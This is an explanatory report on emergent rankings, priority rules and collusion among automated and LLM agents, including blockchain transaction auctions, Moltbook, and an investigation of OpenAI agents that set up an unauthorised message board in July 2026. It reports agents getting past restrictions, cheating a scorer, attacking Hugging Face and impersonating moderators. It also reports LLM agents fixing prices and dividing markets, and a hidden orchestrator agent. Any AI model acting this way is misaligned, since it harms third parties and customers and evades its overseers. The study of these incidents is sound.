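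After Kairos became dominant, the average price fell from roughly $10–30 a minute to $5.65. A second-price auction brings in little money when the strongest bidders become customers of the winner. This hurt Arbitrum's members, who receive the proceeds, and small traders who couldn't afford to bid.

Timeboost didn't end wasteful racing either. About 30% of express-lane transactions reverted. The share of failed transactions across the network fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%, and other changes over the period could account for that. Winners used the lane in only about 11% of blocks on average, while everyone else waited the extra 200 milliseconds.

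The 99.74% figure shows that holding a new auction every minute doesn't by itself rotate the winners. It covers only the auction, so it can't show whether access was any more equal when it depended on speed alone. In September 2026, Arbitrum voted to replace Timeboost with a system that orders transactions by their individual bids, highest first, in rounds of 125 milliseconds.

Base, another network built on Ethereum, already works this way. In July 2025 it replaced one auction every two seconds with ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) estimates that the change cut searchers' priority fees by 59%. The three researchers work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's technology. Lower fees may benefit ordinary users, who pay for the bots' bidding through worse prices.

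Shorter auction rounds bring back some of the advantage of speed. Suppose one bot bids 2 and arrives after 190 milliseconds, and another bids 5 and arrives after 210. In a two-second round the higher bid goes first, but in 200-millisecond rounds the lower one does, because its round closes before the higher bid arrives. Bids still determine most of the order on Base, where Anchuri and colleagues found that a higher bid failed behind an earlier, lower one in at most 1.9% to 2.7% of contested opportunities, measured by value.

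### Why some rules produce hierarchies

The four-way stop has the same basic rule as drone reservation, but nobody has reported a ranking of robotaxi companies at San Francisco's junctions. A car that reaches one junction first may reach the next one last. Going first saves only a few seconds, which would hardly justify trying to win every time. On a blockchain, a bot can compete for thousands of opportunities a day, and the first bot to reach one may take the whole profit, so its owner has good reason to spend heavily on whatever the rule rewards.

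When priority is worth the expense of competing for it, a written rule mostly changes what participants compete on, rather than ending the competition. Arrival order on Arbitrum rewarded fast connections, and the auction rewarded capital and accurate forecasts of each minute's profits. The simulations suggest that drone operators would likewise compete on connection speed instead of early filing once a regulator limited how early they could file. Drone traffic may not yet be heavy enough for companies to compete this hard, since the delays in light traffic were only a few seconds.

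The blockchain cases also suggest that it is easier to replace a rule than to remove the advantages companies have built up under it. Arbitrum's members could vote to abolish the express lane, but the companies that dominated it would keep their capital, software and staff, and could bid in the next auction.

A designer could make small advantages matter less by collecting all requests that arrive within a short window and drawing lots among them. As with turn-taking, the designer would have to stop owners from splitting one agent into several to improve their chances.

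## AI agents observed on shared systems

Robotaxis, drones and trading bots follow priority rules that people wrote. LLM agents have also interacted where nobody had written such rules or staged a contest between them, including on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and on a message board that OpenAI's agents set up without permission in July 2026. Some agents on both were very active, but an agent outranks others only if they follow it because of its position and keep doing so across tasks.

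### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people only watch. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found its database exposed. They counted about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site had no way to check that an account belonged to an agent.

Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts, all part of a bot farm, had written 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the site's first days got no reply, so an account could comment often and still have little influence.

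*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, looked for agents that stayed central in the network and found that influence was short-lived. Agents also changed their behaviour very little in response to one another, which makes a ranking of influence unlikely to form.

Human owners were behind much of what looked like leadership. Most of the agents used software that wakes them at regular intervals, so Ning Li treated irregular posting times as a sign that an owner had stepped in. None of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts that had posted too little to classify. The method probably misses some human influence, because an owner can write an agent's personality and then leave the agent to post on schedule.

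### 1,200 agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but some got past its restrictions, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

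These agents had more reason to cooperate than robots in a corridor do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks were all looking for a general way to cheat the automatic scorer, and one agent's success would not have reduced another's. The board is therefore better evidence about influence and command than about access to scarce resources.

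Most of the messages were conversation. Of those the investigators could sort, about 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked questions or made requests, and only 3,800 were mainly for coordination, such as claims, assignments and instructions to wait. The investigators sorted messages by how they began, so an order that began as a reply counted as information, and coordination was probably more common than these figures suggest.

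### A succession of coordinators

PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board, first asked for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could run for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent over its notes, reasoning that the new agent "can take over research". The new agent called itself PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted.

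The successor assigned other agents to several lines of research into cheating the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents sent the rest. If 1,200 agents had sent equal numbers of assignments, each would have sent less than 0.1%. The successor's share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July.

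The successor's assignments also spread beyond the agents that received them directly, because those agents often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. An agent counted even if it had received only one such task, so the figure doesn't mean that 30% of the agents worked under the successor.

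Other agents took over as the work changed:

| Period | Coordinating agent | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | PHASEONE10841 | Started the board |
| 9–11 July | PHASEONE[big] | Took over the founder's research with a larger budget |
| 11 July | JAN183411, LILY and others | JAN183411 had made a breakthrough in the attack |
| 13 July | CDA23 | Signed its messages to prove who had sent them |

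The successor sent some assignments during the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of its main coordinators. An AI classifier identified the eleven most important coordinators, all of which had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop doesn't show whether the rest could have carried on without the coordinators.

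### Why agents followed

Most agents that joined the attack seem to have done so for their own reasons. The investigators had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the model's labels in detail. Still, if there had been a chain of command, more agents should have joined because another agent told them to.

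Useful discoveries influenced agents more than orders did. Hundreds switched to attacking Hugging Face after one agent found a weakness and another reproduced the result and posted it. The investigators had an AI model score, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did next. They squared the scores, so a message that completely redirected its reader counted as much as 25 messages that had barely any effect. The weighted traffic was highly concentrated, and the most influential message was a bundle of reusable code. This kind of influence looks more like prestige, which others grant freely, than like dominance.

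The successor's assignments had mixed results. One line of experiments on the scorer had largely stopped on 9 July and resumed after the successor put new agents in charge. But the agent it put in charge of predicting machine restarts made little progress, and a different agent later built a working monitoring system.

Some agents did give way, even when doing so hurt their chances at their own tasks. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent agreed, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have given in, although the investigators couldn't confirm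 that it ran the experiment.

This deference was mostly to the group and to an argument. In another case, the agent approving an experiment told the volunteer to proceed only if the volunteer accepted that it could not recover afterwards. An agent with the power to command the volunteer would not have needed its consent.

### Claims, holds and vetoes

Agents also claimed shared files and tools. They named an "owner" for a file and posted HOLD, STOP or VETO to keep others from changing it. In one team, the agent that owned a file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate for taking over.

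This kind of ownership is a priority ordering for a single file, and an agent that owns one file may not own the next. It resembles Maynard Smith and Parker's convention that the first to arrive keeps the contested resource, but these agents could discuss exceptions.

The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and a third noted that many agents were ignoring a hold it was still observing.

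In one case where the rules did work, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the plan after an agent called 38148c vetoed it. The first agent may have been following the veto rule, or it may have deferred to 38148c because that agent had made two of the discoveries behind the attack. No published example shows an agent regularly getting first use of shared tools, but nobody measured this.

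A lasting ranking would also have required agents to know reliably who had sent a message. For most of the period, any agent could post under another's name, and on 13 July one did so by accident and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, including 90 from CDA23, an important coordinator that day. However, at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

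### How well "hierarchy" fits

Commentators have described the episode in much stronger terms. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) describes "a sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs. In *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, Policy Tensor (2026) asks how hierarchy "spontaneously" emerged in "essentially a flat world" and how the agents ended up in a "Big Man polity". In anthropology, a big man is a leader who holds no office and keeps followers through persuasion and generosity.

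Part of this description fits. The successor had no official authority, shared its findings freely and persuaded others to work on its projects. Its assignments passed down through several agents.

But the agents did not start out equal, because OpenAI had launched them at different times with different budgets. The founder handed over its research to an agent that could run for longer, since an agent that is about to stop can't manage a long project. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some of their teamwork may have been learned in training rather than developed on the board.

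The term "Big Man" also suggests a single leader, but several agents coordinated the work within five days, and the successor's share of assignments was falling well before its run ended. The records better fit a loose network with a changing group of coordinators. Some agents had far more influence than others for a while, and a few directed other agents' work, but this did not amount to a lasting ranking.

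The essay also makes the board's beginnings look more sudden than they were. It says more than 50 agents wrote 1,188 messages within an hour, but Wijk and colleagues report that this took three hours. It also says the founder could not have known whether other agents existed, but the founder had noticed others using the same system before it asked for help.

The newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute between people who see the episode as an early machine civilisation and security experts who see an ordinary failure to isolate software. The second view explains how the agents could meet, but not why they divided up the work or listened to some agents more than others.

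### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators used AI to search the transcripts for team structures and coordination, which might have tested the idea of a hierarchy directly, but they had no time to read much of the output. Their estimates of the successor's share of assignments are also uncertain, because they combine counts from two methods of classifying messages.

People could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the incident. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked records of commands, although the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

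The investigators believe they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI redacted the sizes of the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't test how closely an agent's role depended on how long it could run. Fortune (2026) questions why OpenAI gave the investigators only six days on site and limited what they could examine. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports the AI researcher David Krueger's objection that such investigators need to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access. The investigators acknowledge that this kind of concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their findings.

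About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, so hundreds of them could reach the same decision without a leader. For example, two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the investigators believe the second had not copied the first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. The 700 agents' decisions to join the attack therefore can't be counted as 700 independent decisions to follow a leader.

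The events of July also happened only once, with no comparison group. Measuring how much the successor mattered would require similar boards without such an agent. In its game-building experiment, Anthropic could compare groups with and without a named chief executive.

A second OpenAI case doesn't fill this gap. Agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Nolan. Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* puts the total at about 18,000 posts and concludes that these were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Agents on the wiki shared answers and ways around restrictions. They also impersonated the site's moderators, so a title attached to a message there is poor evidence of who was in charge.

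Researchers also hear mainly about groups that misbehave. OpenAI's agents drew attention by cheating and attacking another company, and Import AI (2026) opens its account of a group of Google DeepMind agents that worked on mathematics by reporting that they began to cheat. People rarely publish investigations of agents that share a server without trouble, and those agents may form rankings more or less often than these did.

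## Does a ranking help agents collude?

Agents collude when they coordinate for their own gain at the expense of the people they should serve or compete for. Sometimes collusion is just an agreed order. In bid rotation, bidders take turns winning auctions. In market division, rival sellers each keep to their own product or area.

### Who pays for the order

To an observer, bid rotation can look the same as two robots taking turns in a corridor, and both would score perfectly on the alternation measures from the Honey-Jar Game. The difference is whether anyone else is harmed. Agents that take turns in the Chicken game average 1.5 points per meeting instead of −0.77, and the whole gain comes from avoiding clashes, so nobody else loses anything.

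Compare this with the second-price auction described earlier, where going first was worth €8 to robot A and €5 to robot B. Suppose the money goes to the owner of the corridor. With honest bids, A wins every time and pays €5. If the robots rotate instead, one bids nothing and the other goes first for free. Over two auctions, the results are:

| | Honest bids | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| **A's gain** | €6 | €8 |
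| **B's gain** | €0 | €5 |
| **Owner's income** | €10 | €0 |
| **Total** | €16 | €13 |

The robots gain €7 and the owner loses €10. The other €3 is lost because B goes first once when A needed to more. A priority order is harmless if the agents gain by avoiding waste, and collusive if they gain at the expense of somebody outside the agreement. Robots that settled their conflicts by making pedestrians wait would be colluding by this test, even though no money changed hands.

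*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) notes that bid rotation is much easier to sustain in repeated second-price auctions than in first-price ones. When it is B's turn to win, B can safely bid €20, because it pays only A's bid of zero. If A cheats by outbidding B, A has to pay €20 for something it values at €8. In a first-price auction, B would pay its own bid, so it would have to bid low, and A could beat it by a cent. So the second-price rule, which makes honest bidding the best strategy for a bidder acting alone, also helps a group of bidders protect an agreed order.

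### What a ranking does to a cartel

Sellers in a price cartel have no such protection. Suppose three sellers with equal costs offer the same product. At the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of 1 per round. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost 1 in that round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and everyone earns zero from then on.

As with the Q-learning agents, a seller's discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight it puts on the next round. If a loyal seller gets a share $s$ of the profit in every round, its expected earnings are worth

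$$s + \delta s + \delta^2 s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-\delta}$$

Undercutting is worth 1, so the seller stays loyal only if

$$\delta \geq 1-s$$

With strict rotation, one seller takes the whole profit in each round. The seller that has just had its turn has the most reason to cheat, because it earns nothing in this round or the next. Keeping to the agreement is worth $\delta^2/(1-\delta^3)$ to that seller, which is at least 1 only if $\delta$ is about 0.755 or more.

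| How the sellers share the profit | Seller most tempted to cheat | Discount factor it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | All equally | 0.67 |
| Strict rotation | The one that has just had its turn | 0.755 |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | The one with 10% | 0.90 |

Under the ranking, the top seller would stay loyal with a discount factor of only 0.40, but any one seller can break the cartel. A steep ranking therefore makes the cartel harder to hold together.

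The leader can compensate for this. If every seller's discount factor is 0.8, the last seller needs a 20% share to stay loyal, and the leader could raise it from 10% to 20% by giving up 10 points of its own 60%. Punishment is harder, because a cheat already expects to earn nothing afterwards. The leader would need a penalty from outside the market, such as shutting the cheat out of a shared server. To keep the last seller loyal with only a 10% share, that penalty would have to cost it at least 0.625 times the sellers' combined profit per round, imposed in the round after it cheats.

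These thresholds may rarely matter to software that changes prices often. A seller that discounts the future by 10% a year and sets prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round, so it would keep colluding for a share of 0.03%. Shares matter more when rivals are slow to notice a price cut, when a seller expects the market to end soon, or if the agents care little about later rounds. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that researchers don't clearly understand how LLM agents discount future profits.

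### Price fixing among equals

LLM agents can reach high prices without a leader or any instruction to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of agents in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. The agents could observe each other's prices but not exchange messages, and their prices quickly settled well above the competitive level. Reasoning about avoiding price wars contributed to this. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage on the subject from another session, the agent set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

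Anthropic tested larger groups in its August 2026 experiments. Three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and competed to sell it, each for its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent also proposed dividing the market in round 1, warning that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offering to coordinate which niches each agent would cover.

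When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed minimum price, because sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price when they compete fully. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices were. Agents may easily get a private channel, since OpenAI's agents set up a message board without permission.

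Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how patience and the number of sellers affect prices. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and set each agent's patience through a discount factor in its instructions. Two patient agents (0.95) priced 22% above the competitive level. When a patient agent was paired with one told to consider only the current round, they priced 10% above it, and two agents of the latter kind priced at about the competitive level. This broadly fits the theory that impatient sellers weaken a cartel.

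When sellers were more patient, the markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Groups of five never reached stable collusion in 1,000 rounds. Impatience doesn't easily explain this, because five equal sellers in the simple cartel would need a discount factor of only 0.80 to sustain collusion. This comparison is rough, since the products in the experiment were not identical. More likely, the agents failed to settle on a common price, which a leader might help them do.

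### Auctions and divided markets

Lin and colleagues studied market division by having two copies of the same model each run a firm that could sell the same two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The agents couldn't communicate. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product. Agents never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have raised their short-term profits.

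Some specialisation would be harmless here, since it moves production to the cheaper firm. But consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. By the model's formulas, that means a price of about 69 instead of 63. Customers paid more even though production had become cheaper, so the arrangement fails the test of who bears the cost. The firms also colluded in a run where their costs were 49 and 50, when shifting production to the cheaper firm could save almost nothing.

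In auctions, agents' communication and instructions both affect how they collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used LLM agents as buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other and less under regulatory oversight. Pressure to make more profit led them to collude sooner and at higher levels. Fish and colleagues also found collusive results in first-price auctions, similar to those in their pricing experiment.

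In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents lowered their bids together until they reached the best combined payoff. They had been instructed to aim for low bids, signal their intentions by bidding low and punish an opponent that took advantage. The result therefore shows that the agents could carry out a collusive strategy, but not that they would choose one unprompted.

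### Leaders that earn less than their followers

A leader can make coordination easier by offering a focal point, an obvious price for everyone else to match. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) examines 15 years of petrol prices in one urban market. It finds that, over about three years, the dominant firms used price leadership and experimental price changes to coordinate the market and raise margins.

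LLM agents can also take this role. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), LLM agents set high prices that simple undercutting programs then followed. When LLM agents competed only with each other, some configurations led to near-monopoly prices and others to competitive ones.

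But the followers have an incentive to charge slightly less than the leader. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up four-seller markets with different combinations of models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each model was from its company's cheapest tier, with reasoning set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Google's Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the average opening price of any other model.

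Markets with only DeepSeek sellers captured 24% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and markets with only Gemini sellers captured 72%. Markets with two of each captured 73%, so Gemini's presence seems to have kept prices high for everyone. The increase over the average of the two single-model markets was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

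The evidence on who profited is stronger. In the mixed market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent gap gave the DeepSeek sellers 87% of the extra profit available to them, compared with 59% for Gemini. Once the market had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. As with the guineafowl, the most influential individuals did not have the best access to the resource, which here was profit.

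Tolerating a small undercut has the same effect as the leader's extra 10% in the cartel calculation, because the follower earns more by going along. Human sellers have done something similar. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that the Australian price leaders Coles and BP raised their prices first and let smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, win extra customers for a few hours before raising theirs.

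A leader may not speed up agreement, though. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one and concluded that the larger model led and the smaller one followed, and that this stabilised collusion. The pair's prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large models. But they took an average of 458 rounds to reach stable collusion, compared with 195 for two large models. The difference in size did little to weaken collusion, but these figures don't suggest that it helped.

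A cartel that depends on a few agents is also easier to break. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), firms run by LLMs chose how much to produce and drove prices up to 200% above the competitive level. The collusion broke down when the researchers forced a few dominant agents to choose what was best for them in the current round.

### When one algorithm reacts faster

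A leader that can punish undercutting quickly is in a much stronger position than Gemini was. If the other sellers in the three-seller cartel can respond after a quarter of a round, a seller that undercuts earns only 0.25 before its profit disappears. The seller with a 10% share then needs a discount factor of only 0.60, instead of 0.90, to stay loyal. If the others can respond after a tenth of a round, even a seller that cares only about the current round gains nothing by undercutting.

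*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) analyses a market with one fast firm and one slow one. The fast firm commits to an algorithm that undercuts its rival soon after the rival lowers its price. The slow firm can't change its price again until the next period, so it does better by keeping its price high from the start. The strategy works even if the slow firm considers only its current profit and therefore couldn't take part in an ordinary cartel.

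Brown and MacKay also show that the fast firm can earn more than it would under full collusion, and that customers can end up worse off. Without the speed advantage, commitment still raises prices, but the rival gets a disproportionate share of the profit. This may help explain why Gemini, which kept its price high but seldom punished undercutting, earned less than its followers.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) used hourly data from five major online retailers and found that they changed prices at different regular intervals. Those that changed prices more often appeared to use automated rules.

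*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) argues that a fast algorithm can lower prices and destroy its owner's margins by undercutting a rival and provoking the rival to cut prices faster too. A firm may therefore choose a slower algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can also arise without any threat of punishment when a common type of learning algorithm faces a rival that chooses its prices to exploit how that algorithm learns.

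Evidence on unequal information is also mixed. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, hiding one agent's prices from the other reduced the markup from 22% to 7%. But *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that competition weakened and margins rose in a real petrol market after an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from fast, detailed data on its rivals' prices. The firm's lack of data acted as a commitment, because it could no longer react quickly to price changes. A regulator that slows down only one seller, or cuts off its data on rivals' prices, could therefore raise prices by accident.

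### The missing experiment

No study described here assigned ranks to otherwise identical agents, varied those ranks and measured how much the agents colluded. Lee came closest by varying which models shared a market, but the leader emerged from the models' behavior and wasn't assigned. Keppo and colleagues varied model size, which also changes ability. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) varied how unequal simulated firms were to study how they divided the profit, but unequal firms are not the same as ranked agents. Anthropic named a chief executive in its game-building experiment but didn't measure collusion there.

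The effect probably depends on what a higher rank gives an agent. A larger share of the profit should make lower-ranked agents more likely to defect. The right to announce a price first should make agreement easier, and the ability to respond faster should discourage defection. Researchers could test these predictions separately by giving identical agents a private channel and assigning each advantage at random. They would also need an unranked group for comparison, because Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds without a ranking.

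They would also need to measure prices, not just messages. *Colosseum* (2026) tests teams of LLM agents that are supposed to cooperate. It distinguishes collusion that affects what agents do from collusion "on paper", where agents try to collude with almost no effect. A leader might get every agent to promise a high price but fail to stop the lowest-ranked one from charging less.

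## What a ranking does to human oversight

A cartel that depends on a few dominant agents is easier to break up because a regulator can concentrate on those few. A ranking might also help people who run groups of AI agents, because they could concentrate on the agents at the top. But if the agents formed the ranking themselves, those people may be relying on a list of priorities that the agents no longer follow.

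### Why a ranking might help

A settled order leaves people fewer conflicts to deal with. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If each pair has two conflicts a day and a person spends a minute on each conflict, deciding all 380 takes more than six hours. If the agents settle 95% of them by rank, the person has only 19 left. Turn-taking or a coin toss would save just as much time, though, so the time saved is a reason to have some rule for settling conflicts but not a reason to choose ranks.

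A ranked group may also give people a single agent to address. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which people shut down an agent that assigns work to others and it passes the shutdown on to every agent it started. For this to work, a designer has to build a hierarchy of command, not just a ranking of access.

Leaders that emerge by themselves may be too rare or too short-lived to serve this purpose. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of LLM agents that shared a forum. In 149 of 707 runs, the agents gave at least eight instructions, but one agent led throughout in only five of those. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) calls the hierarchy among OpenAI's agents in July "real but fragile".

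Rachum and colleagues suggest a third benefit. They hypothesise that advanced agents that have to balance their own needs against their group's, as people do, may be "more interpretable and corrigible" (easier to understand and correct), because human operators may recognise their own way of deciding in the agents. They did not test this. They cite an experiment in which people found agents more fluent and trustworthy when the agents had an explicit hierarchy, but the designers had written that hierarchy. Familiarity can also mislead people, who may assume that a leader is the most competent agent, whereas ranks in Chicken Coop seem to have been a matter of chance.

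Evidence on whether a hierarchy improves the agents' work is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one agent in each team assigned the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising LLM agents on 25,000 tasks. Agents that acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than centrally coordinated agents and 44% better than fully autonomous ones. A fixed order of turns may therefore help even where a manager doesn't. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence contradictory, partly because researchers often change the prompts, roles and tools along with the hierarchy.

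### Why a ranking might hurt

An unwritten order can override the written one. Suppose a hospital's rule puts medicine robots ahead of cleaning robots, but nothing enforces it and the robots learn from experience. Under the Chicken payoffs, a medicine robot does better to yield whenever it expects a cleaning robot to press in more than 5/13 of their meetings. If the cleaning robot developed a habit of pressing that often early on, the medicine robot still does better to yield, despite the rule. A manager who reads the rule will believe that medicine robots go first, and may notice only that deliveries are late.

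A mistaken or hijacked leader can also mislead everyone who follows it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file named after the list, and agents that found it took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An agent that others habitually followed could spread an error like this even faster.

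Removing the leader wouldn't remove every shared mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. It found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Ranks can make it hard to say who is responsible for a bad result. Suppose agent C misses a deadline because it has yielded to agent A 30 times. Nobody ordered C to wait, each decision was reasonable, and none caused the delay on its own. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that investigators can attribute such an outcome only to the whole set of agents involved. Before anything goes wrong, an operator can name a person to answer for each agent.

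*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* describes a 2026 experiment that deliberately created a hidden hierarchy. One agent edited and redistributed the others' messages, which then appeared as automatic policy updates. The other agents' instructions described them as equal team members, so anyone who checked only those instructions would have seen a group without a leader. According to the title, the hidden orchestrator suppressed protective behaviour.

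### Predicting the order before deployment

Rehearsals can show what kind of ranking to expect, but not necessarily which agent will be at the top. In Chicken Coop, identical groups nearly always formed a linear ranking, but the order varied from group to group. An operator who rehearsed with many fresh groups of six identical agents would probably find each agent at the top about one time in six, so the rehearsals would give only the odds of each agent leading the real group.

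An operator can more easily predict the ranking when the agents differ in a way that affects it. If one has a faster connection, it may come first in nearly every rehearsal, and the operator can correct the difference before launch.

Even a good forecast can go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test with a handful of other agents but competes with dozens for scarce slots six months later. In Bonabeau and colleagues' model, more frequent contests alone can turn an equal group into a ranked one, so a test with few contests might show no ranks.

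Rehearsals are harder to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. In 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interacted with those of other laboratories, and proposed neutral test environments. Reid and colleagues report that several projects had begun to develop such environments by August 2026.

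### Reading ranks from an access log

An operator who can't predict the order can measure it once the agents are running, by applying Rachum and colleagues' dominance test to each pair's meetings, the times when both agents wanted the same thing. If A pressed its claim in 18 of 20 meetings with B, and B pressed its claim in 4 of the 20, their shares are 0.9 and 0.2. The gap of 0.7 is above the test's cut-off of 0.55, so A dominates B.

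Here is an invented log for four agents, with 20 meetings for each pair:

| Pair | First agent pressed | Second agent pressed | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | 4 | 0.70 | A dominates |
| A and C | 19 | 2 | 0.85 | A dominates |
| A and D | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | A dominates |
| B and C | 17 | 5 | 0.60 | B dominates |
| B and D | 18 | 3 | 0.75 | B dominates |
| C and D | 13 | 8 | 0.25 | Neither dominates |

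A ranks first and B second, while C and D tie for last. The operator needs to compare the agents in pairs, because their overall records can mislead. A pressed in 95% of its meetings, B in 65%, C in 33% and D in 20%, which wrongly suggests that C ranks above D. Overall records can also hide a cycle of three agents, because each presses half the time and so all three look equal.

Twenty meetings are enough to detect a strong pattern but not to measure it precisely. If two agents decided every move by tossing a coin, a gap above 0.55 would appear in only about one pair in 5,500. But if the meetings are independent, the 95% margin of error around the gap between A and B is about 0.22, so the true gap could be as low as 0.48. Eighty meetings would halve the margin.

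The operator also needs to know which agent got the resource. If two agents always reach for the same resource and a tie-break always favours one, as in the dining philosophers test, the gap in pressing is zero even though the other agent may starve.

An agent that has given up is harder still to find. Suppose D stops asking for a tool because it is never given access. The log then contains no further conflicts involving D, so the group looks more peaceful. The operator could catch this by comparing the log with a list of unfinished tasks that need the tool.

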